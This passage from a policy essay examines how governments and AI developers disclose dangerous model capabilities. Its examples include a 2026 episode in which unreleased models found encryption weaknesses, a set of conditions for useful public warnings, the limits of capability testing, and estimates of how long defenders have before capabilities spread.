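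The act also provides for warnings that don't start with the developer. A panel of independent scientists can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The office has the power to demand documents, test the model and, if necessary, restrict it. None of the American routes has an equivalent. But alerts and safety reports go to the AI Office, and the act's confidentiality rules limit what it can pass on. Hospitals, for example, would hear of the danger only if someone then chose to write a notice for them.

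The state laws may not last in their present form. In June 2026 a bipartisan discussion draft in Congress proposed a federal AI framework that would temporarily override some state laws, according to Pillsbury. The administration also dislikes state regulation of AI, and the Justice Department has joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. However, that case doesn't concern SB 53, and a president can't cancel a state statute by executive order.

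A federal law could improve on the state rules if it required developers to report capabilities to a specified agency. California's Office of Emergency Services can already accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule in place of the state's own. If Congress overrode the state laws and put only the June order in their place, American developers would no longer have to tell any government in the country what their models can do.

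## What happened when AI developers reported weaknesses in encryption?

In 2026, unreleased AI models at Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. Both companies told the US government, though apparently no law required them to, and officials warned the public on 2 December. The officials did not say what the weaknesses were or which kinds of encryption they affected.

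### What the encryption protects

When a customer opens a bank's website, the browser checks that the site belongs to the bank and sets up a secret key with it to scramble their traffic. Much of this still relies on two older methods, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. They protect web traffic, online banking and card payments, according to Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*. Computers also use them to check that a software update comes from its real maker.

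Both methods rely on a calculation that is easy to do and very hard to reverse. In RSA, the bank picks two large secret primes, p and q, and publishes their product, N = pq. Anyone who can work out p and q from N can impersonate the bank. In elliptic-curve cryptography, everyone knows a starting point G on a curve. The bank picks a secret number k, adds together k copies of G using a special rule for adding points, and publishes the result, P = kG. An attacker has to recover k from P. On the common 256-bit curves, the best publicly known method takes about 2^128 steps, far too many for any computer.

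A large quantum computer could solve both problems quickly. Nobody has built one, but spies can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it later if someone does. The US standards agency NIST has therefore been releasing "post-quantum" standards since 2024. Two of them, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures, use lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Roughly speaking, an attacker sees a point slightly off the grid and has to find the nearest grid point. This is easy on graph paper, but nobody knows a fast way to do it in hundreds of dimensions, even with a quantum computer.

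A remedy therefore existed before AI models found anything wrong with the older methods. The government also had a timetable. In June 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to move their most important systems to post-quantum methods for keys by 2030 and for signatures by 2031, and to finish the whole transition by 2035 (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). NIST followed in October with its own plan, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026).

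### From rumours to an official warning

Anthropic had shown in July that its models could find new attacks on encryption. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes one attack that seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature method, and another on a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data with a shared key. Neither attack affected any system in use, so Anthropic could publish both without putting anyone at risk.

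By late November, people on social media were speculating about something much worse. One rumour was that AI had found a factoring method whose running time grows slowly enough with the length of the number to make RSA useless. On 28 November the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase said it had seen no specific information about an immediate practical threat, as Otto (2026) reported the next day in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*.

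Otto reported on the new Cryptography Incident Review Group, which has 21 members from universities, research institutions and industry in the United States, Europe and Asia. It advises on how to disclose attacks on encryption and whom to tell. Steve Weis, who works at Anthropic, announced the group but said it was independent of the company. The group's members serve in a personal capacity, and its website didn't explain how they would choose cases or whether they had any formal authority.

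On 30 November Anthropic published a new theoretical attack, which its unreleased models had found, on the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. It had already shown the work to the review group and the government. The group concluded that the attack needs a large quantum computer and vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which are already impractical. It called the scale of the attack "galactic", according to ABC News' *'Do not ignore this'* (2026). Anthropic agreed that the result had no practical consequences for today's systems, but it had less long-term confidence in "structured" lattices, the kind that both standards use.

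Two days later, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the NSA and CISA issued an official warning about a different matter. Their joint statement said that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies did not think these discoveries presented "an immediate and widespread threat".

The NSA (2026) separately told the owners, operators and suppliers of national security systems, which handle the government's classified and military information, to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. It advised them to list where they use vulnerable methods, decide which systems to fix first and buy equipment whose algorithms they can change later. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) notes that these operators already faced a deadline of 1 January. Amazon, Anthropic,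 Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle backed the government's call the same day.

NIST (2026) posted a short statement late on 3 December, saying it remained confident in its post-quantum standards and promising an earlier date for retiring the older ones. The Record reported that Britain's NCSC, which American officials had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. The NCSC also saw no immediate threat.

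On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that they had separately found the weaknesses "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. They did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were unrelated to Anthropic's lattice papers. The companies planned to move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had previously planned.

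### Two findings that readers mixed up

| | Anthropic's lattice result | The undisclosed findings |
|---|---|---|
| Who found it | Anthropic | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately |
| What it concerns | The mathematics behind two new post-quantum standards | Some older encryption now in use; no official has said which |
| What outsiders can read | The research | A few general statements |
| Who is known to have checked it | Independent cryptographers | US and British agencies |
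| Danger today | None | Not immediate, according to the agencies and the companies |
| Official advice | Keep using the new standards | Move to the new standards sooner |

The announcements were badly timed. On Monday Anthropic reported a slight doubt about the new standards, and on Wednesday the government told everyone to adopt them faster. Anyone who thought the two announcements were related could easily conclude that AI had broken the new standards. The agencies could have prevented this with one sentence, but nobody explicitly denied it until the companies did on Saturday. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, calls the disclosure process "messy and confusing".

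### How the warning travelled

The private report seems to have worked well. The companies say they told the government promptly and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They haven't published the dates, so outsiders can't check how prompt they were. Reuters' sources said Anthropic had paused its cryptography research in October at the NSA's request (Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). If the findings were the reason, the government knew about them for at least a month before it issued a public warning.

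The government was also able to check the report, because the NSA employs many mathematicians. The British agency's confirmation gave the public some reason to believe that the report was more than company promotion. The difficulty of the check depends on the kind of attack, as the cryptographer Matthew Green explained when writing about the July findings in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026). The HAWK attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone with the code can see whether it recovers the secret key. An attack that only reduces an impossible number of steps to a smaller but still impossible number can't be tested by running it. A computer-checked proof helps, but experts still have to confirm that it proves the right statement. Outsiders don't know which kind of attack Anthropic and OpenAI reported.

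The NSA's choice of readers was odder, because its most detailed advice went to organisations that shouldn't have been using the suspect methods. It wrote to operators of national security systems because it has authority over those systems. Its guidance told them to find and remove several methods, including some that websites, software makers and cryptocurrencies use widely. But Matishak and Martin point out that none of these methods was approved for national security systems in the first place. Banks and hospitals got a general statement about working together. NIST, which sets the civilian standards, was a day late and gave no technical details.

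The eight companies' support partly made up for this. They run much of the world's cloud computing and make most of its browsers and phone software, so they can change the encryption used by a very large number of people who never read an advisory. Briefing a few such suppliers may protect more people than a public notice does. But these companies can't update all equipment. The NSA warned that some equipment has its signature checks built into the hardware, and owners may have to replace it.

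The agencies' wording also made the threat hard to judge. In the joint statement, they denied an "immediate and widespread" threat. In its own release that day, the NSA wrote that the discoveries, together with quantum computing, posed "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. The two descriptions are compatible, since a danger can be significant without being immediate, but readers had to reconcile them without knowing what the danger was. The denial also left open the possibility of an immediate threat to a few targets. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Edoardo Persichetti, who has done research in mathematical cryptography, was surprised to see such a warning from the NSA. Its rarity probably made people take it more seriously than the agencies intended.

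Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, added to the alarm. "Do not ignore this," he wrote on 2 December, saying that his company had been briefed and that the matter was "a big deal". He added that organisations should assume anything using RSA or elliptic curves could be at risk. He later softened his warning and told people to follow the NSA's guidelines. Shostack (2026), in *Pointers to cryptographic analysis*, called those guidelines "not very clear" and referred readers to explanations by outside experts, including SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026).

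Bitcoin fell sharply. Traders had reason to worry, because a bitcoin belongs to whoever can sign for it with an elliptic-curve key. A bank that loses confidence in its key can replace it and reverse a fraudulent payment, but nobody can reverse a bitcoin theft. Google and Mozilla responded more usefully by speeding up their moves to newer encryption. The experts in Geller's report, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (2026), saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but they also wanted businesses to change algorithms quickly.

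### The complaint about silence

The security researcher Soghoian (2026) makes the fullest criticism in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*. He objects that the government named no algorithm and that NIST's expression of confidence seems to concern only the published lattice research. As he understands it, the cryptographers who know more are sworn to secrecy and, if they speak, risk losing access to information about the most important event of their careers.

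Other people speculated about what had not been disclosed. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought the public was reading too much into the advisories. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, looked at which algorithms the NSA had told operators to remove. He inferred that the secret might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. The guidance allowed larger versions of older methods, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap, which fits his theory but doesn't prove it. The security writer Bruce Schneier then said a reliable source had told him that P-256, one of the most common curves, was "broken".

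Schneier cautioned that cryptographers use the word "broken" differently from everyone else. They may call a method broken when an attack takes fewer steps than it should, even if the attack is still hopeless in practice. If an attack on P-256 took 2^100 steps instead of 2^128, it would be about 270 million times faster, but a machine doing a billion billion steps a second would still need some 40,000 years. Bitcoin also uses a different 256-bit curve, so an attack on P-256 might not work against it.

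Soghoian worries most that panic will lead to rushed work. He compares the coming change to the computer repairs before the year 2000, but without the years of planning and testing, and thinks a hurried migration could take down important systems. Prince's first post would have been a poor basis for deciding how to migrate. A company that uses RSA in one place and elliptic curves in another would also want to know which to replace first, and the agencies didn't say.

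Soghoian also asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses. There is no public evidence that it did, or that it used them to read foreign messages, but only people with access to classified information can say for certain. He doubts that the government's process for deciding whether to disclose software flaws applies to attacks on the mathematics of encryption. If he is right, no rule requires the NSA to give other departments a say when it finds such an attack itself.

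### The case for saying little

A software maker can end an embargo by releasing a fix that most customers can install within days, but replacing encryption worldwide takes years. Publishing the attack method now could give attackers that long to use it. Publishing would also expose messages they have already recorded, which nobody can re-encrypt.

Even naming only the algorithm would help an attacker with a strong AI model. Chainguard heard that something was coming in PHP and found the flaw in a single evening. A foreign laboratory that knew a particular curve had a weakness could work on that curve alone. Anthropic and OpenAI had each found weaknesses separately, which suggests that others could too if they knew where to look.

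Naming the affected encryption method would also have changed the main advice very little, because the answer to a weakness in any of the older methods is to move to the post-quantum standards. The decision to withhold the attack method is therefore easy to defend. The decision to withhold the name is less clear-cut, because Valsorda could infer a likely candidate from the guidance anyway. Attackers can read the same guidance and are better at such inferences than the people the agencies were trying to help, such as hospital administrators, so the agencies may have kept the name mainly from those people.

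None of this justified leaving so much else unclear. The agencies could have revealed almost nothing to attackers and still said that the new warning was unrelated to the lattice papers, explained what they meant by "immediate and widespread", and told ordinary companies what to do that month.

### The proposal to restrict research

The argument soon shifted from whether to publish weaknesses in encryption to whether to look for them. According to the Reuters report in Geo News, the NSA has been considering rules that would require people in the AI industry to have a government security clearance for sensitive cryptography work. The rules would also limit how commercial users can use AI models to find weaknesses in encryption, and require companies to show the NSA significant findings first. The agency had shared the proposals with AI companies, but Reuters couldn't establish whether they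 would be binding or who would enforce them. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had already paused such research at the NSA's request.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called codebreaking a "huge national security issue" and thought the government was right to decide "who sees what when". His company was less accommodating in its joint statement with Anthropic. The two companies argued that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

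Soghoian put the objection more bluntly to Reuters: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." One of Reuters' sources said the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. American AI companies also employ many foreign cryptographers, and a clearance rule might forbid some of them to read their own work.

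People also have historical reasons for distrust, and Castro (2026) gives two examples in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*. In 1993, the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper Chip, an encryption device whose spare keys would have been held by government agencies. The computer scientist Matt Blaze found a serious flaw in it, and the administration eventually abandoned the proposal. In the second example, the NSA secretly influenced a NIST standard for generating keys, which NIST later withdrew. In both cases, outside researchers had good reason to check the government's work. Castro works for a technology policy think tank that generally opposes restrictions of this kind, but these examples are hard to dismiss.

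The proposals need to be judged separately. Limits on commercial users resemble what Anthropic and OpenAI say they are already doing, which is adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop attacks on widely used encryption. Such limits are difficult because a cryptographer testing a new standard asks much the same questions as a spy. Giving the NSA a first look would mostly make compulsory what the two companies did by choice. Without a deadline, however, an agency that intercepts foreign communications could keep a useful weakness secret indefinitely. The clearance rule would do the most harm, because it would reduce the number of people who can check an attack or design a replacement just when both jobs have become urgent. Geller (2026), in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*, reports that both industry and independent experts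 think research controls would damage national security.

### Why this was an easier case than most

The episode shows that a developer can report an alarming discovery by an unreleased model, a government can check it, and a public warning can follow, without a law requiring any of these steps. It also shows that some organisations will act on a warning that leaves out the details. But the companies known to have acted quickly have large security teams, and some had private briefings. There is no evidence yet that any small bank or water utility has acted.

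The outcome owed much to luck, above all because replacement algorithms were ready after governments had spent years preparing for a different threat. In July, Green had already remarked, in a passage reposted by Willison (2026), that there could be no better time for AI to become good at codebreaking, since the world was already changing its algorithms. The agencies could therefore tell people to speed up an existing plan. They would have no similar plan to speed up if a model learned to design a dangerous pathogen.

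It also helped that both companies known to have found weaknesses were American and willing to talk to their government, and that the weaknesses apparently left time to act. A criminal group running an open-weight model would have reported nothing, and if the attack had been practical, a badly worded statement would have been disastrous. The finding was also unusually safe to verify, because mathematicians can check an attack on encryption without attacking anyone, while testing whether a pathogen design works could itself be dangerous.

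The replacement algorithms could also have turned out to be vulnerable. The July attack on HAWK had seriously weakened a proposed post-quantum method, and the November papers concerned the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. If the models had found a practical attack there, the organisations that followed the government's advice most promptly would have been the most exposed. The NSA's instruction to buy equipment whose algorithms can be changed later is useful because it doesn't depend on anyone having guessed correctly which mathematical problem will stay hard.

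## Why is a dangerous capability harder to warn about than a software flaw?

The PHP flaws of October 2026 were well suited to a public warning. They had catalogue numbers, outside researchers had shown that the attack worked, and PHP's developers released a fix with the announcement. A company that finds its AI model can do something dangerous may lack a name for the problem, a simple way to prove it and a fix.

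### Five conditions for a useful warning

A warning about a technical danger is likely to do more good than harm if

1. the agency can name the danger precisely,
2. someone besides the finder can check that it is real,
3. a remedy exists,
4. the agency can reach the people who must apply the remedy, and
5. publication helps those people more than it helps attackers.

CISA applies similar tests of naming, evidence and remedy before adding a flaw to its known-exploited list, but its evidence test is stricter. According to CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, neither published attack code nor a researcher's demonstration qualifies a flaw for the list. Someone must have tried the attack on a system without the owner's permission. A laboratory test of an AI model is only a demonstration, so under CISA's rule an agency couldn't warn about a capability until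 somebody had misused it. The agency could warn earlier if it required only that someone else be able to check the danger.

Even CISA doesn't wait for proof of serious harm, as its quick deadline for the PHP flaws showed. If a product such as a mail server has no update, CISA can, as a last resort, make agencies take it off their networks. But an agency can't disconnect a model that a criminal is running somewhere else.

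The experiments with website owners showed that a warning's success depends heavily on reaching the right person. It is harder to measure whether publication helps attackers more than defenders, and AI researchers have argued about this since 2019.

### The argument over borrowed rules

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that writes text, but held back the largest version because people might use it to mass-produce fake reviews and news articles. OpenAI called this staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", an older term from security research for reporting a flaw privately before making it public.

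OpenAI's critics borrowed arguments from computer security too. Rowan Zellers, whose team at the University of Washington had built a fake-news generator called Grover, argued that bad actors could easily build their own and that defenders needed a copy to study. Richard Socher, the chief scientist at Salesforce, first objected that such models weren't dangerous, but later accepted that they were and gave the danger as a reason to publish his own team's model. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt GPT-2 and released it to show that withholding it was futile. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, pointed out that security researchers often keep a flaw secret for only about a month.

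Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) recommended in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* that good practice from computer security be adopted wherever it applied to AI. They also asked whether AI needed its own procedure for reporting vulnerabilities in confidence. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), the latter a co-author of the 2018 paper, concluded in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that the rules for software flaws often didn't suit AI research.

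Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it or learning it from each other, and whether they could use it. Publication helps attackers most if they are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe also ask whether defenders already know of the danger, how many more people would work on a solution after publication, whether a good solution is possible, and what it would take to get everyone to adopt it.

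Software flaws are relatively easy to warn about. A vendor can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves, so secrecy offers limited protection.

Weaknesses in other fields are harder to fix. In 2003, Matt Blaze showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the locks with ones that had no master key, and locksmiths accused Blaze of irresponsibility. Drones can approach an oil facility from any direction and hit it at many points, so its owners can't simply block their path. Nuclear research is the most extreme example. If scientists had published their methods of enriching uranium in the 1960s, India and Pakistan would have become better able to destroy each other's cities but hardly better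 able to protect their own.

Shevlane and Dafoe think AI misuse often resembles the master keys more than the software flaws, because it exploits ordinary social habits. In one early case, criminals cloned a chief executive's voice and used it on the telephone. They exploited people's useful habit of recognising colleagues by voice, which engineers cannot patch.

Automatic detection might help, but attackers can train their models to evade it. When Grover's developers removed the fake articles their detector caught, it did worse on the rest until they trained it on many new examples. Screening telephone calls for cloned voices would also mean monitoring private conversations and wrongly flagging some real ones. Newer fake pictures are also harder for people to spot. American adults identified pictures from early versions of Midjourney, an image generator, about 71% of the time, but those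 from models released since 2025 only 54% of the time, according to a December 2026 finding in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

### Objections to secrecy

Publication makes more difference to most wrongdoers than to a government, because they have less talent and computing power. The usual objection is that serious attackers will get the knowledge anyway, and Shevlane and Dafoe accept that some governments could. Rich defenders, such as large technology companies, can often make the same discovery themselves too, so publication may help them little.

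Researchers also say that if they don't publish, someone else soon will. Shevlane and Dafoe reply that each researcher should ask what rule the whole field ought to follow. That is reasonable advice for a profession with shared norms, but it is less useful to a security agency, which must decide what to publish knowing that laboratories in other countries may follow a different rule.

The history of tools that find software flaws gives the best argument for openness. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan point out that such tools have been better than people at finding flaws for years. Fuzzers, for example, feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs to see what makes it fail. Anyone can download these tools, yet they came to be used mainly for defense, partly because defenders have better access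 to the systems they test. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the internet's early years were rough, with 15-year-olds taking down major shopping sites.

This is good evidence about models that find software flaws, but much weaker evidence about cloned voices or pathogens, because the result depended on defenders being able to repair what the tools found. Similarly, *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) agrees with Shevlane and Dafoe that releasing AI models openly favours attackers more than releasing ordinary software does, but stresses that the balance varies with the model and its use.

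Shevlane and Dafoe call their conclusion tentative. They consider only security, leaving out other benefits of open research such as faster science and outside scrutiny of laboratories. They were also writing mainly about research papers and code, which can show an attacker how to do something, but an agency can warn that a model has a dangerous ability without explaining how to use it.

### Applying the conditions

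The five conditions give quite different results for four dangers that involve AI.

| Condition | Software flaw found by a model | Cloned-voice fraud | Weakness in a cipher | Help with designing a pathogen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agency can name it precisely | Yes, with a CVE number | The trick, but seldom the tool | Yes, but the name may help attackers | Only in general terms, if the notice is to be safe |
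| Someone else can check it | Yes, on a test machine | Yes, from recordings and payment records | Usually, if mathematicians see the method | Only in part, because a full test could be dangerous |
| A remedy exists | Usually an update | Habits such as ringing back | A new cipher, if one is ready | Several partial protections |
| The agency can reach those who must act | The vendor, but not every owner | Banks, but few of the people who answer the phone | Large suppliers quickly, small owners slowly | Some of them, across several industries |
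| Publication helps them more than attackers | Usually, once a fix is out | Yes, since criminals know the trick | It depends on how soon owners can switch | Perhaps for a general warning, but not for the details |

Publicising cloned-voice fraud is safe because criminals already know that voice cloning works. But the advice to ring back has to reach the whole population, and people may have forgotten it when the call comes. With the cipher, a few large suppliers can protect many users, but until they do, a precise warning could show attackers where to look.

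An agency can reduce either weakness by asking banks to delay suspicious payments or by briefing the large suppliers in private before it publishes. Help with designing a pathogen is the worst case because it falls short on every condition, and improving one can make another worse. For example, a more precise notice would be easier to act on and check, but also more useful to an attacker.

### No patch and no vendor

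When a model finds a flaw in PHP, the finder can tell PHP's developers, who control the code. Anyone who installs their fix is rid of the flaw. A pathogen exploits weaknesses in human bodies, and nobody can send everyone a fix for those. A vaccine is the closest thing to a patch, but scientists can't always make one. Shevlane and Dafoe note that there is still none for HIV. Even a successful vaccine has to pass trials, be manufactured and reach people who are willing to take it.

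An AI developer can train its model to refuse dangerous requests or block them with a filter, much as a software vendor can patch a flaw, but this only makes that developer's model safer. A software flaw exists in a particular program, whereas several developers can independently train models with the same dangerous capability, and some may release them without safeguards. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, warn that biotechnology may favour attackers so strongly that defenders would struggle even with better models.

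Kapoor and Narayanan stress that an attacker with a model's advice would still need materials, specialised equipment and practical skills that are hard to learn from text. Others can intervene at those stages. Firms that make DNA to order can check their customers and orders, suppliers can keep track of dangerous materials, and health agencies can watch for unusual outbreaks. A warning would need to include different instructions for each of them, and none of them could remove the danger alone.

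Defenders need to know much less than an attacker does. Shevlane and Dafoe observe that people can build protection against a nuclear bomb without knowing exactly how to make one. Similarly, a DNA company can check its customers more carefully without reading what the model wrote. An agency could therefore leave out the most dangerous details and still give defenders most of what they need.

Even a warning without details can be dangerous. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the risk of harm from spreading true information an information hazard. An agency could reveal that some model has the ability, which model it is, how testers drew the ability out, or what the model produced. The testers' prompts and the model's output would help an attacker most. But revealing only that some model has the ability could still encourage people who have the skills but had assumed that AI wouldn't help them.

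Firms that receive a vague warning may not believe it or may not know how much to spend in response. An agency could publish only the precautions and send the evidence privately to people who need it to make decisions, such as officials who fund disease monitoring. The agency would then have to be confident in the evidence, because few outsiders could challenge it.

### How much can a test establish?

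An engineer who receives a good report of a software flaw can run the attached script and watch the program fail. A claim that a model "can help design a pathogen" is less specific. It might mean that the model saves an experienced scientist an afternoon, or that it lets a beginner do something they otherwise couldn't. *FUSE* (2026), which proposes a common way to test dangerous capabilities, argues that a definition has to begin with a threat model, a description of the attacker and their goal. Many existing tests cover a single ability or one company's models, and their results can't be combined into one profile.

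The result also depends on how the testers use the model. They might ask it a question once, or give it a web browser, let it write and run programs, and have it try again after each mistake. *Frontier Lag* (2026) calls a capability claim that omits this set-up "really just a claim about a testing configuration". It cites Apollo Research, an AI testing organisation, which observed that models that fail without tools or supporting software often succeed once testers supply them.

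A model can become more dangerous after its developer has finished testing it. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed five kinds of improvement made after the original training, including better prompts, access to tools and extra training. They estimated how much more computing power the original training would have needed to produce the same gains. Most of the improvements were equivalent to using more than five times as much, and some to more than twenty times. The extra training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original. The review is three years old and included no new experiments, so the exact figures may not apply to current models, but anyone who has a model can still attempt such improvements.

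The form of the questions can mislead too. Multiple-choice tests are easy to mark, but an attacker doesn't get a list of possible answers. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) predicts, based on tests of other kinds of behaviour, that relying on multiple-choice questions will misrepresent the risks from models' biological and cyber knowledge. It calls testing this prediction directly its most urgent next step.

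Even a realistic test gives an uncertain result if testers run it only a few times. In AISI's simulated attack on a company, Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three. If the attempts were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is about 26% to 88% for Mythos and 7% to 65% for GPT-5.5. These ranges overlap so much that ten attempts per model are too few to show that Mythos was the better attacker. Its success on AISI's second simulation strengthens the evidence that it was.

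Failed tests can also be weak evidence that a model lacks a capability. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds a quarter of the time has about a 6% chance (0.75^10) of failing ten times in a row. An attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n, so a model that succeeds only 5% of the time has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts. This matters in computer attacks if attempts take little effort and the victim doesn't notice the failures. It matters less for pathogens, because testing the model's advice takes physical work.

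Testers can measure how much a model helps more directly in an uplift trial, which compares people with and without access to the model. For biology, they have to give the volunteers harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous ones. A large difference would be good evidence that the model helps beginners, but experts could still disagree about how well the harmless tasks represent the real ones.

An agency can reasonably warn on such evidence if it reports how uncertain it is, as intelligence agencies do when they write "very likely". It could state which model the testers used, how many attempts they made and which tools they gave it. If the agency announced only that a model was dangerous, other governments that disagreed could not tell whether they were disputing the model's abilities or the way it was tested.

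### A warning can still buy time

A warning without a patch can still be worthwhile if it arrives before attackers get the capability. Pilz and colleagues explain why defenders may have some time. They describe the performance p that a developer gets for an investment i as

p = f_a(f_h(i)).

The function f_h is the amount of computation that the money buys, and f_a is the performance that the developer's algorithms get from that computation. As hardware and algorithms improve, the same money buys a better model and the same performance costs less. The developers with the most money therefore tend to reach a dangerous capability first, and others reach it later. For example, training an image-recognition program to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 but only about $5 by 2021.

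Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy, argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that governments can't keep a fixed level of capability out of reach forever, because copying it becomes too cheap, but that they can prepare while it is still rare. She calls the time before a capability spreads an "adaptation buffer". For pathogens, she suggests screening DNA orders, storing protective equipment, expanding disease monitoring and developing medicines that work against many threats. Governments can do all of this without revealing exactly what a model can do.

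*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) sorts preparations for harmful uses of AI by whether they prevent the use, stop it from succeeding or limit the damage afterwards. A water utility that expects AI-assisted attacks could strengthen its logins to keep intruders out and practise running its pumps by hand in case they get in. Practising manual operation would be useful even if the warning was wrong about which flaw the attackers would use.

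How long defenders have may depend on how quickly the price of using AI falls. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark, or standard test, falls about 13-fold a year (Roodman and Bye, 2026, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*). At that rate, a task that costs C₀ today would cost C₀ / 13^t after t years, or about C₀ / 3.6 after six months.

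The cost of reaching a given score falls more slowly over time, which matters for warnings. It falls about 75-fold a year soon after a model first reaches that score, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Suppose a dangerous task costs $100,000 when a developer first discovers that its model can do it.

| Yearly fall in cost | Cost after six months | Time until the cost reaches $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
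| 4.7-fold (the rate two years after the first success) | $46,100 | 18 months |
| 13-fold (the average rate) | $27,700 | 11 months |
| 75-fold (the rate just after the first success) | $11,500 | 6 months |

An agency warns about a new capability when it first appears, which is when its cost seems to fall fastest. If the agency plans around the average rate of decline, it may overestimate how much time defenders have.

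These figures are only a rough guide to when criminals will have a harmful ability. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) used five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill, none of which measures how well a model attacks a company or helps a beginner in a laboratory. Even in mathematics, the rate at which prices fall depends on the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates of a 24.5-fold yearly fall on one mathematics benchmark and a 3.23-fold fall on another.

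Other measures show prices falling more slowly still. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) found that listed prices per token, adjusted for model quality, fell by about 40% a year, but the data didn't establish any fall in the price of completed tasks. These results are compatible with Epoch's because Zhu measured prices across the market, whereas Epoch looked for the cheapest way to reach a particular score. An attacker would presumably also look for the cheapest way, but would have to pay for failed attempts and checking as well as the successful answer.

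A capability could also remain out of reach after its theoretical cost had fallen sharply, if the developer refuses to sell access or the model rejects dangerous requests. But Toner warns that a new technique might suddenly make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, leaving hardly any time to prepare.

The delay before openly available models catch up measures access more directly. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less on several general tests. Kapoor and Narayanan put the gap between the frontier and publicly available models at a few months at most. They use this to argue against relying on restrictions, but such a short gap also means that an agency can't spend long deciding whether to warn.

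Defenders don't get all of that time either. Pilz and colleagues count from when a developer discovers the capability, whereas *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) counts from when the developer tells a government. Suppose an open model matches the capability nine months after its discovery. If the developer takes two months to confirm the result, officials test the model for one month and agencies take two more to agree on a notice, the recipients have four months left. PHP's developers could have written their repair in that time, but a health ministry might still be looking for money to buy masks.

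Some recipients of a warning will waste part of the time it gives them. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), which proposes giving defenders early access to AI tools, argues that market incentives alone won't make even leading companies adopt them in time. A small hospital has less money and fewer staff for adopting them. Warnings would probably achieve more if they came with funding or technical help.

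Agencies could also warn earlier, when tests suggest a dangerous capability is close. Toner cites OpenAI's report on its Deep Research system, which described the company's models as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. She took this as a sign that the time for preparation had already begun. Some of these early warnings will be wrong, so agencies would do well to begin with precautions that are useful anyway, such as better disease monitoring, and save expensive or disruptive ones for when the evidence is stronger.

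## How would a disclosure system built for AI capabilities work?

An agency can warn people in time only if it learns of a test result early, and someone must then decide who else should know. Coordinated vulnerability disclosure settles most of this for software flaws. In June 2024, a group of AI policy researchers proposed a similar process, called coordinated disclosure, for dual-use capabilities, which are model abilities that could cause serious harm but that defenders can often use too. They developed the proposal through interviews with 66 experts from government, AI companies, universities and non-profits. They wanted to give defenders as much time as possible before the public, and therefore attackers, heard about a capability.

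### Four gaps

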